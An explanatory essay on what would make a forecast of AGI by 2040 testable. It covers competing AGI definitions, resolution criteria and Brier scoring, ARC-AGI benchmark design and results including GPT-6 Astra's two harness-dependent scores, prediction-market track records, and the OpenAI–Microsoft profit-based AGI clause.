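# Testable forecasts of AGI by 2040: benchmarks, profit targets and the record of past predictions

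## What makes a claim about AGI testable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly human breadth of ability. A chess program may beat every living player but be useless for anything else, whereas an AGI could also handle a tax return, a legal brief or an unfamiliar board game, much as a person can. People who follow the field often forecast when AGI will arrive. A typical forecast is "AGI by 2040", meaning on or before 31 December of that year.

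People do not agree on what would make a forecast of AGI by 2040 true. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, reviewed both remarks in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. It added that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. If the term is still this loose in 2040, believers and sceptics will both be able to say they were right.

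### Three families of definition

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. The term spread independently of his paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on powerful AI, and the researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He also had doubts about the word "general", since no real system will ever be good at everything. The term's meaning has since changed. By some of the older definitions AGI came several years ago, as Musser observed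 in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts competing definitions of AGI by what counts as achieving it, which gives five families plus a position that rejects any threshold. Three broader families are enough to follow most arguments about when AGI will arrive.

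One kind of AGI definition requires ability across the range of human cognitive tasks. The most exact version is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which reserves the term for systems able to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It proposes checking this with the kinds of test that psychologists use on people, covering abilities such as reading, writing and mental speed separately so that strength in one cannot hide weakness in another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not itself general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general.

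Another family of definitions is based on how efficiently a system learns. François Chollet argued for this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high score on a task proves little, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If a program needs ten million practice games to reach a level that a person reaches in fifty, the two play equally well, but on Chollet's view the person has shown far more intelligence. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests built on this idea, defines AGI in *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans."

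Even a single organisation can change its definition of AGI. ARC Prize (2025) also offered a working definition under which AGI is reached once nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defined it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. These definitions could be met at different times. For example, people might be unable to find an easy task that a system fails, while the system still needs a hundred times more practice than a surgeon to learn surgery.

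The remaining family is economic. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the Charter that month. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

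An economic test is attractive because it tracks what happens to work, which is what most people care about. ARC Prize grants that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but calls it an incorrect measure of intelligence because, as Chollet argues, skill at a task can come from preparation. Aguilera Briones adds that a machine may displace a worker simply because it is cheap, and that a machine may match human thinking in areas where nobody pays for the work. Both objections seem right insofar as the forecast is about intelligence, but they carry little weight if it was only ever about the labour market.

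Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which family of definitions is used. People often argue that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones tested this argument against the competing definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The systems could qualify under a definition based on task performance, provided one accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. They did not meet the learning-efficiency standard, or the well-educated-adult standard when it was applied across the whole range of abilities, where they had severe gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. The economic standard gave no answer without evidence that AI had replaced labour on a broad scale. The systems have changed a good deal since then, so these results are out of date, but the disagreement came from the definitions rather than from different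 estimates of what the systems could do.

### The parts of a testable claim

Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can publicly judge a claim that AGI has arrived until someone fixes the definition of AGI, the comparison class, the tasks and the rule for certifying success. A forecast is judged years after it is made, so it also needs to specify an event, a threshold, test conditions, a judge or data source, a deadline and a rule for unclear cases. Forecasters call these written terms the resolution criteria, and to resolve a question is to declare its outcome under them. If a believer and a sceptic bet on "AGI by 2040" and write nothing else down, they may have no agreed way to decide who won.

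Suppose a believer and a sceptic disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2040, but don't specify what event would count as its arrival. In 2040 the believer points to a system that passes every university exam it is given, and the sceptic replies that it still learns far more slowly than a child. Both are using a reasonable definition of AGI, so the system's performance doesn't settle their disagreement.

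So they agree on the Charter's wording, but find that it has no usable threshold. "Most" might mean more than half of all occupations, of all tasks, or of all wages paid. If AI does 60% of paid tasks better than people but can take over only 20% of jobs from start to finish, the believer can count tasks and say the threshold has been met, while the sceptic can count jobs and say it hasn't. "Humans" is also ambiguous, because the median adult, the educated adult and the specialist are very different standards. Aguilera Briones treats the failure to pick one as the decisive weakness of loose performance claims.

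Test conditions can change whether a forecast comes true. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and input. One harness let the model carry forward only the notes it selected, while the other also preserved its reasoning state between requests. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" that did not name the harness would have been correct by one score and wrong by the other.

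A testable claim must also name a judge. Otherwise, a believer can cite the company that built the system, and a sceptic can cite a professor who disagrees. Aguilera Briones argues that a company's financial interest in a verdict does not make the verdict false, but that such a verdict is a poor basis for a public standard, especially if the company also chose the test.

A testable claim needs a deadline that specifies more than a year. "By 2040" could mean by the end of 2039 or by the end of 2040, and the date that counts could be when a laboratory first runs the system, when the public can use it, or when someone publishes the result. If a company reveals in March 2041 that it first ran such a system in autumn 2040, the forecast is correct if the deadline was the end of 2040 and the first run counts, but wrong if the system had to be public by then.

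Something unexpected is likely to disrupt the test, so a testable claim also needs a rule, set in advance, for what happens then. The test's owners may replace it with a harder version whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, or the only company able to pass may refuse to take it. The rule could be that the question resolves "no", that a named person picks the nearest substitute, or that the bet is off. Without such a rule, believers and sceptics will disagree over whether to count a system that did not pass but that believers think obviously would have.

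### A clear criterion may still miss AGI

A claim that fills in all six parts can be checked, but it may not be a claim about AGI. For example, it could be easy to check the forecast that "a company with more than a thousand employees will announce in a press release that it has built AGI", but the result would mostly show what companies are willing to announce. ARC-AGI scores and the $100 billion profit figure in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft are more serious proxies, or measurable stand-ins for AGI, but they too may not show that AGI has been built. According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize itself cautions against treating a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

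Just as often, a definition comes close to what people mean by AGI but is too vague to test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". That is probably closer to what most people have in mind than any puzzle score, but it is nearly impossible to judge whether a system meets it, because "pretty much" doesn't specify which tasks the system could fail and still qualify. Other criteria are both vague and a poor match for what people mean by AGI. One example is "AI will change everything", since electricity arguably changed everything without being intelligent.

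*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* goes too far in taking the stricter view that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. Aguilera Briones, who grades definitions on whether competent people would agree about the outcome of a test, notes that a low grade shows only that a definition serves public judgement badly, not that it misdescribes intelligence. Whether a criterion is good enough also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants an early warning may accept one that is sometimes met too early, while two people with money at stake would not. For a forecast, the practical course is to choose a clear criterion and argue openly and separately about how much of AGI it captures.

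### Probabilities, median dates and scores

Few careful forecasters answer a question about 2040 with a plain yes or no. They give a probability, or a median date, which is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. People often misread median dates as predictions that nothing will happen earlier. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median of 2047 for machines that, unaided, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance of the same event by 2027. Those two figures put the chance by the end of 2040 somewhere between 10% and 50%. They do not fix it any more closely, and they certainly do not make it zero. (For the full automation of labour, the median in the same surveys is 2116.)

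To grade a probability after the fact, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where, as he wrote, people had argued for more than half a century about how to tell a good forecast from a bad one. In its common form, the score for a yes-or-no event is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result:

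score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A confident forecast scores slightly better than a cautious one when it is right and much worse when it is wrong. Squaring the error also removes any reason to exaggerate. A person who believes and reports a 70% chance expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person reports 90%, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for someone who knows nothing and says 50%.

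Even with flawless criteria, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If someone gives AGI by 2040 a 70% chance and it does not arrive, that does not prove the forecast wrong, because it allowed a 30% chance of that result. An outcome can still favor one forecast over another. If one person said 90% and another said 10%, and AGI arrives, the first had given that result nine times the probability.

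If a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred unrelated events, about seventy should happen. If only fifty do, bad luck is not a believable explanation, because the odds of fifty or fewer are below one in ten thousand. The forecaster's average Brier score would be 0.29, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by saying 50% every time. Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Calibration is necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient, since a forecaster can be well calibrated by repeating the base rate, the frequency of comparable events in the past, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

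Whether AGI arrives by 2040 is a single outcome, so forecasters have to be judged largely on their answers to other questions, preferably ones about AI that resolve sooner. The answers to these questions are usually related. If AI progress stalls, a forecaster who bet on continued progress in fifty different ways will lose most of those bets together, so the record provides much less evidence than fifty independent forecasts would.

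## Does a high score on an ARC-style test show that AGI has arrived?

Some of the clearest AI forecasts that resolve before 2040 concern scores on the ARC-AGI tests, because ARC Prize publishes the scoring rules, runs the tests itself and can report a result on the day a new model comes out. But a high score does not show that AGI has arrived. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026, and ARC Prize wrote in the post announcing the score that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize was right not to make that claim, because of what the tests measure and how it scores performance in a game as a percentage.

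### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet introduced the original ARC test in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. His formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Under this definition, a system rates higher if it learns a wider range of tasks or tasks less like those it practised (which Chollet calls greater generalization difficulty), and lower if it started with more relevant knowledge (its priors) or needed more practice (its experience).

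Suppose two adults speak Italian equally well after a year of lessons, but one grew up speaking Spanish and the other Mandarin. By Chollet's definition, the Mandarin speaker has shown more intelligence, because she reached the same skill but started with less relevant knowledge.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a person or a large AI model, so ARC is a practical substitute. Its tasks need very little prior knowledge and allow very little practice, so differences in score should mostly reflect how well the test taker learns on the spot.

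### From grid puzzles to games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the newest version of the test, also describes the earlier versions. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. The test taker has to produce the output for a new input grid.

In the first pair of a simple puzzle of this type, the input might have a closed blue ring on a black background, and in the output the inside of the ring has turned yellow. A solver could guess that yellow goes next to anything blue. The second pair has a ring and a straight blue line, and only the ring gains any yellow, so that guess is wrong. In the third pair, the ring has a one-cell gap and stays empty. The rule must be to fill any space that blue encloses completely. The test grid contains two closed rings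 and a broken one, and the solver has to get every cell of the output right.

Solving an ARC-style puzzle takes no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that a ring is one object with an inside and an outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers to other puzzles help little. Each also comes with only a handful of examples, too few for the statistical learning that language models depend on.

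ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used more complex rules, which involve several steps or symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 people, who took about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, not even on what counts as winning.

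An ARC-style game might require a player to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route. It might open on a maze with a red block in one corner and a hollow green shape in another. The player finds that the keys move the block and that each move shortens a white bar at the edge of the screen. When the bar runs out, the level restarts, so moves are evidently limited. She steers the block into the green shape and nothing happens. On the way back she crosses a purple tile, and the block rotates a quarter turn, so that it points the same way as the green shape. She tries the shape again, and the next level appears, with a longer maze and two purple tiles.

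That game is invented, but a real one called ls20 gives an idea of the difficulty. It has seven levels, and the player has three lives on the first. Someone pressing keys at random would win that level about once in 355 tries. ARC Prize lets the opening levels be this easy because they serve as tutorials, and aims for odds of a random win below one in 10,000 on other levels. ARC Prize has published attempts at ls20 by 13 people, six of whom finished it.

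### How ARC Prize scores a game

For each level that an AI completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. An AI can't take 100 actions on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run at five times the median human count, which is 50 actions here. An AI that finished at the limit would score 4%, and one that hadn't finished by then would score 0% for the level.

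Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that plays the first four perfectly but never finishes the fifth gets 10/15, or 66.7%, as ARC Prize explains in its documentation. The overall score is the average across games, so 25% may come from a system that finishes every game with twice as many actions as the baseline, or from one that plays a quarter of the games perfectly and fails the rest.

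When scoring ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper on what limits AI systems in these games, points out that reasoning between moves is not counted. The score also doesn't reflect how much data the developers used in training. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures a narrower kind of efficiency than Chollet's definition, which counts all priors and experience.

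At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize has changed it once, on 14 April 2026, when it switched to the median player on each level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize said that one lucky run could set an unreasonable baseline, and that a single weak level could leave a player well short of 100% even if they beat the baseline on almost every level. A trader in a prediction market on the test had scored only 76.6% for this second reason, although he finished eight levels in 469 actions against a baseline total of 577.

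The revision barely changed AI scores, which were close to zero. The best launch score was 0.37% under the old rule (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 0.50% under the new one (Anthropic's Opus 4.6).

A bigger problem is that the baseline for a 100% score uses the median of only those players who completed the level. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, based on at least two people finishing each one. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. In total, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the twelve who tried sp80 did.

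momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, called the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result they wanted. Chollet defended the design on Hacker News. The formula follows an established measure from robot navigation, he wrote, and the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, who usually produced five or more full solutions per game. The accusation seems too strong, since ARC Prize published its formula and the human data that allow others to criticise it. But "humans score 100%", the phrase in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a composite of successful players. A typical person walking in off the street would score a good deal less.

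### From near zero to saturation

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for years. In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's paper on the second version, puts the best score in early 2024 at about 34%, although developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 55.5%. That December, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored between 75% and 88%, according to the notes to *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. By September 2026, *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on whether high ARC scores reflect real competence, described the test as nearly saturated.

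Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2. At its launch in March 2025, eWeek reported 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro, at $200 a task, and an average of 60% for the human panel. That summer xAI's Grok 4 reached about 16% and OpenAI's GPT-5 9.9%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. In its results for the year, ARC Prize (2025) gave verified scores of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system from Poetiq that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro draft, check and revise its answers in a loop. Systems later overtook the human panel, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The post also raised the question of why the human figure was so low, since on some tasks only two to five people out of nine had found the intended solution.

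ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months. The best verified score was 0.50% in the spring, and Astra's results came out on 3 September.

Some of this progress may be less impressive than it looks. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 have private test puzzles so that developers can't train on the answers, but these closely resemble the public ones. A developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on millions of the results. The model would then have little left to learn during the test. ARC Prize thinks something like this has happened, deliberately or not. In its testing, it gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the ARC colour code.

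In Chollet's terms, part of the score may come from experience the developers gave the system rather than from intelligence, and ARC Prize admits that it doesn't know how large a part. *PotARCin* addresses the same worry by examining whether a system that has inferred a rule can reuse it in closely related tasks. For example, someone who understands the ring puzzle should be able to spot a mistake in another person's solution. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones and published only 25 of the 135, which should make it harder for developers to prepare their systems for the test.

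### The Grand Prize is a separate contest

None of the commercial systems above could win the ARC Prize Grand Prize with the scores reported, because it requires 85% on the fully private set during an official contest, with code that the team makes public and within a compute limit. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a task, and Poetiq's system cost about $30, roughly 70 times the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their leading models private.

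The gap between the two kinds of result is large. In 2025, Poetiq had a verified score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2, while a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA won the contest with 24%, using a small model that cost 20 cents a task. Nobody has reached the 85% mark in a contest. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize judged that reaching that accuracy was mostly an engineering problem, but that matching the efficiency would take new scientific ideas.

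ARC Prize changed its rules for 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, to guarantee the best team the Grand Prize whatever it scores. News in late 2026 that a team has won would therefore be little evidence of whether open systems have reached 85%.

### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's two scores come from harnesses that differ in what information the model keeps during a game. Each game takes many turns, and the test software sends the model a new request on each turn. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only its own notes from turn to turn. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its earlier reasoning, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compressed the history when it grew too long.

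ARC Prize ran both versions at several settings for how hard the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

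When Astra had only notes, extra thinking raised its score by 24 points. Once it could keep its reasoning, extra thinking made little difference to the score. Running Astra with more thinking also cost less, because it finished the games in fewer moves.

The higher score is awkward for ARC Prize, which in March ruled out harnesses on its official leaderboard on the grounds that a future AGI would not need task-specific help. It had good evidence for that view. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with three of the public games in mind, in effect supplying some of the intelligence themselves. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one further game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness.

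That objection is harder to apply to the Provider Adapter. Remembering earlier reasoning helps with almost any long task, and nothing in ARC Prize's description of the software is specific to these games. People who take the test remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, so 99.9% is arguably the fairer score to compare with theirs. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because it does not depend on memory features that one company built for its own model. ARC Prize now reports both scores. In March it predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would be built into the companies' own products.

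Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It did this by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it made up. But it cost far more per game than the human testers did. The semi-private set that ARC Prize used has 55 games, so the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game. The testers received about $130 for a session in which they tried nine games on average, plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to less than $20 a game.

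### How forecasts about ARC turned out

One of the earliest ARC forecasts was on Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions. isinlor (2020) posted the question *Will early 2020 AI solve at least 20% of previously unseen IQ-test*. The community's final forecast gave a 99% probability of yes. The winning program reached the 20% level that spring, and the question resolved yes.

The 85% level was harder to foresee. The four people who answered Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* gave a median date of 8 July 2026, but Metaculus resolved the question to 20 December 2024, about a year and a half earlier. A nearly identical question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), was still open in November 2025, when its 19 forecasters expected the event on 18 June 2026. The reason may be a difference over cost. According to a comment on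 a similar question at Manifold, o3 had passed 85% but at a cost far above the contest limit, so two people could have read the same news and resolved "85% on ARC" in opposite ways.

Manifold traders were too optimistic about the Grand Prize. In December 2024, they gave a 49% chance in *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, and the prize was still unclaimed when 2025 ended. They underestimated the strongest commercial systems. In October 2025, they gave a 6% chance that the top ARC-AGI-2 score would reach 50% that year, and Poetiq scored 54% within about two months. If the market counted systems like Poetiq's, the 6% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.88, close to the worst possible.

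The Manifold market on the year of the Grand Prize runs until 2041, but it can now resolve to 2026 without anyone scoring near 85%. Its terms count any award of the prize, even if ARC Prize changes the threshold, and ARC Prize has guaranteed the payout for 2026. In February 2026, before that guarantee, traders gave a 40% chance to 2025–26 and 38% to 2027–28, presumably based on how fast they expected AI to improve.

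Another market, Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*, was about whether ARC Prize could still make a test that is easy for people and hard for AI. It stood at 82% in April 2025. The market's creator set the human target for ARC-AGI-2 at 60%, so the best AI had to stay below 30% for three months after the launch. The best score stayed well below that, and even Grok 4's 16% later that summer would have been low enough.

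The hardest case to settle is Manifold's market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which was at 16% on 1 May 2026. One trader had put the chance below 1%. The market resolves yes if a model matches or beats the human baseline during the year, as judged by the test's developers. In September they wrote that Astra had surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency. But several traders had read the baseline as a score of exactly 100%. Astra fell just short of that at 99.9%, and its score with the Standard harness was far lower.

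In an early 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the writer took o3's result as clear evidence that the best models had far less general intelligence than people. The writer expected models two years later to be "somewhat better than today, but only somewhat", and suspected that at least one well-known deadline for AGI would pass before any system solved ARC-AGI-2.

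The evidence about o3 was sound enough, but the forecast of slow progress was wrong, since the best score rose from 3% to 54% within about eight months. The prediction about deadlines is hard to grade because the post doesn't name a deadline or say what would count as solving the test. The main error was to treat a low score on a new test as a sign that there was a long way to go. ARC Prize looks for tasks that current AI fails, so a score near zero at launch mainly shows that it found some.

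### Does failing prove more than passing?

The same post states a popular rule that a system that fails ARC is not AGI, but a system that passes isn't necessarily AGI either. The post uses hangman as an example, since a model that can't play it is far from AGI but wouldn't become AGI by learning to. If the rule is correct, sceptics can cite any low score as evidence that a system is not AGI and still dismiss high scores.

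The second half of the rule is well supported. ARC Prize says the ARC-AGI-3 games have a bounded format, fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent real-world complexity. A system could master all of them and still be unable to run a small shop for a year. Aguilera Briones raises a related concern that Chollet's whole approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

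A failing score is weaker evidence against AGI than it looks, because a system with human-level generality could still fail. People failed more than half of their attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and nobody concludes that they lacked general intelligence. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% with one harness and 98.4% with the other, so someone who had seen only the lower score would have mistaken a memory problem for an inability to learn. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance in the games depends on perception, not planning, in which case some failures may reflect poor perception more than poor reasoning. ARC Prize disputes that perception was the limit, because the Duke harness let a model play one game well using the same input.

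Failing an ARC-style test is usually stronger evidence about whether a system is AGI than passing one, but a pass is still evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an AGI would pass a given test 95% of the time and a strong system short of AGI would pass it 40% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is AGI by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, and a fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth. The more often systems short of AGI pass, the weaker the evidence from a pass. Such systems have already beaten ARC-AGI-1 and 2, so a high score on a similar test is weaker evidence of AGI now than it would have been in 2019.

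### Can a series that keeps changing ever confirm AGI?

ARC Prize has released a harder version of its test each time AI caught up, so critics can reasonably ask whether any result would ever count as success. Publicity has added to this doubt. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as a way to detect AGI. Five months later, AI achieved a high score on the test, but ARC Prize said that AGI had not arrived.

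ARC Prize says that it never meant any single version of its test to mark the arrival of AGI. It said at the launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. The series measures the remaining gap between people and machines, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "a moving target" by definition. ARC Prize's founders, Knoop and Chollet (2025), said in *ARC Prize Foundation* that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap towards zero. Under the working definition that ARC Prize gave in 2025, AGI arrives when a search for new gaps finds none.

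This reply is coherent, and it answers the charge that ARC Prize is simply moving the goalposts. But it counts AGI as having arrived when a search for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI fails, and how convincing that failure is depends on how thorough the search was. ARC Prize might run out of ideas or money while such tasks still exist. It also has an interest in finding more of them, since its work depends on them. For this to work as a test, someone would have to specify in advance who searches, for how long, and what counts as easy for people.

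Successive versions of the ARC test have become harder for people. The typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle took people half a minute. ARC-AGI-2 tasks took five minutes and the average tester got 60%, while a successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of eight minutes and most attempts on the public games failed. Tasks that are easy for everyone and hard for AI may be becoming scarce, at least among abstract puzzles on a screen. The next version may be harder still for people. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (March 2026) reported that work on a fourth version had begun and that ARC Prize planned a fifth. In September ARC Prize was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. Few ordinary people could do well at either. A test of that kind could be valuable, but failing it would no longer show that a machine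 lacks an ability everyone has.

### Thresholds still open for 2040

AI has already met most of the familiar ARC thresholds, so they are no use for a forecast about 2040. These include 85% on ARC-AGI-1 with no limit on cost, the human average on ARC-AGI-2, and 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, so a forecast of 90% is still open. Scores rose to that level from 0.5% in under six months, so it would be surprising if 90% took until 2030, let alone 2040, provided that ARC Prize keeps running the test. A forecast of exactly 100% is also open, but the result would depend more on a few unlucky moves than on intelligence.

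The open-source thresholds are more demanding. No contest entry has reached 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set within the compute limit, and a forecast about that threshold would need a new judge once the contest ends this year. ARC-AGI-3 has its own open-source contest, which uses a private set of 55 games. Success there would show that cheap, public software can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. It would be stronger evidence of how widely the ability had spread than of whether AGI existed, because private systems are likely to succeed years earlier.

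Forecasters could also predict that, by the end of 2040, two consecutive years will have passed without any group managing to publish a test where ordinary people average at least 60% and the best AI stays below 30% for three months. These figures come from the 2025 Manifold market, which shows that people can bet on such wording. The forecast would need a list of groups seriously trying to create such a test, a panel of typical adults and a fixed rule about harnesses. It would come much closer to Chollet's idea of AGI than any single score, but it would still leave out abilities that no short test can capture.

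## Can a profit figure define AGI?

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to about $100 billion in profit, though according to the most detailed reports, it did not require anyone to earn the money. People often quote the figure as OpenAI's real definition of AGI. It made some sense as a way for the two companies to divide money and rights, but it fails as a definition because a company could earn that much without AGI, or build AGI and earn far less.

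### Pre-AGI technology and capped profits

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) said it planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to.

If OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI, it could cut off Microsoft's access to the technology, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which relays reporting by The Information. The clause was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of such a system, as *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* explains, but it also gave OpenAI a possible way out of the contract.

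OpenAI was already using two descriptions of AGI. In the announcement, Brockman described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. The contract used the Charter's test of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. A system could pass that test by doing ordinary office work well, without being a world expert in anything. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

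The profit figure comes from another decision in 2019, when OpenAI, a nonprofit, set up a "capped profit" company beneath it to raise money. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed maximum, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. For example, an investor who put in $1 billion with a cap of ten times the investment could receive at most $10 billion.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the real cap would limit much. In an email that GeekWire found among the court documents, she wrote that it was "larger than 90% of public companies". She expected Microsoft to profit from OpenAI mainly by selling it cloud computing through Azure.

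### The 2023 agreement

Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in January 2023, and the companies added a financial test to the AGI clause. The Information reported the wording in December 2024, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents that OpenAI had given investors put that total at about $100 billion.

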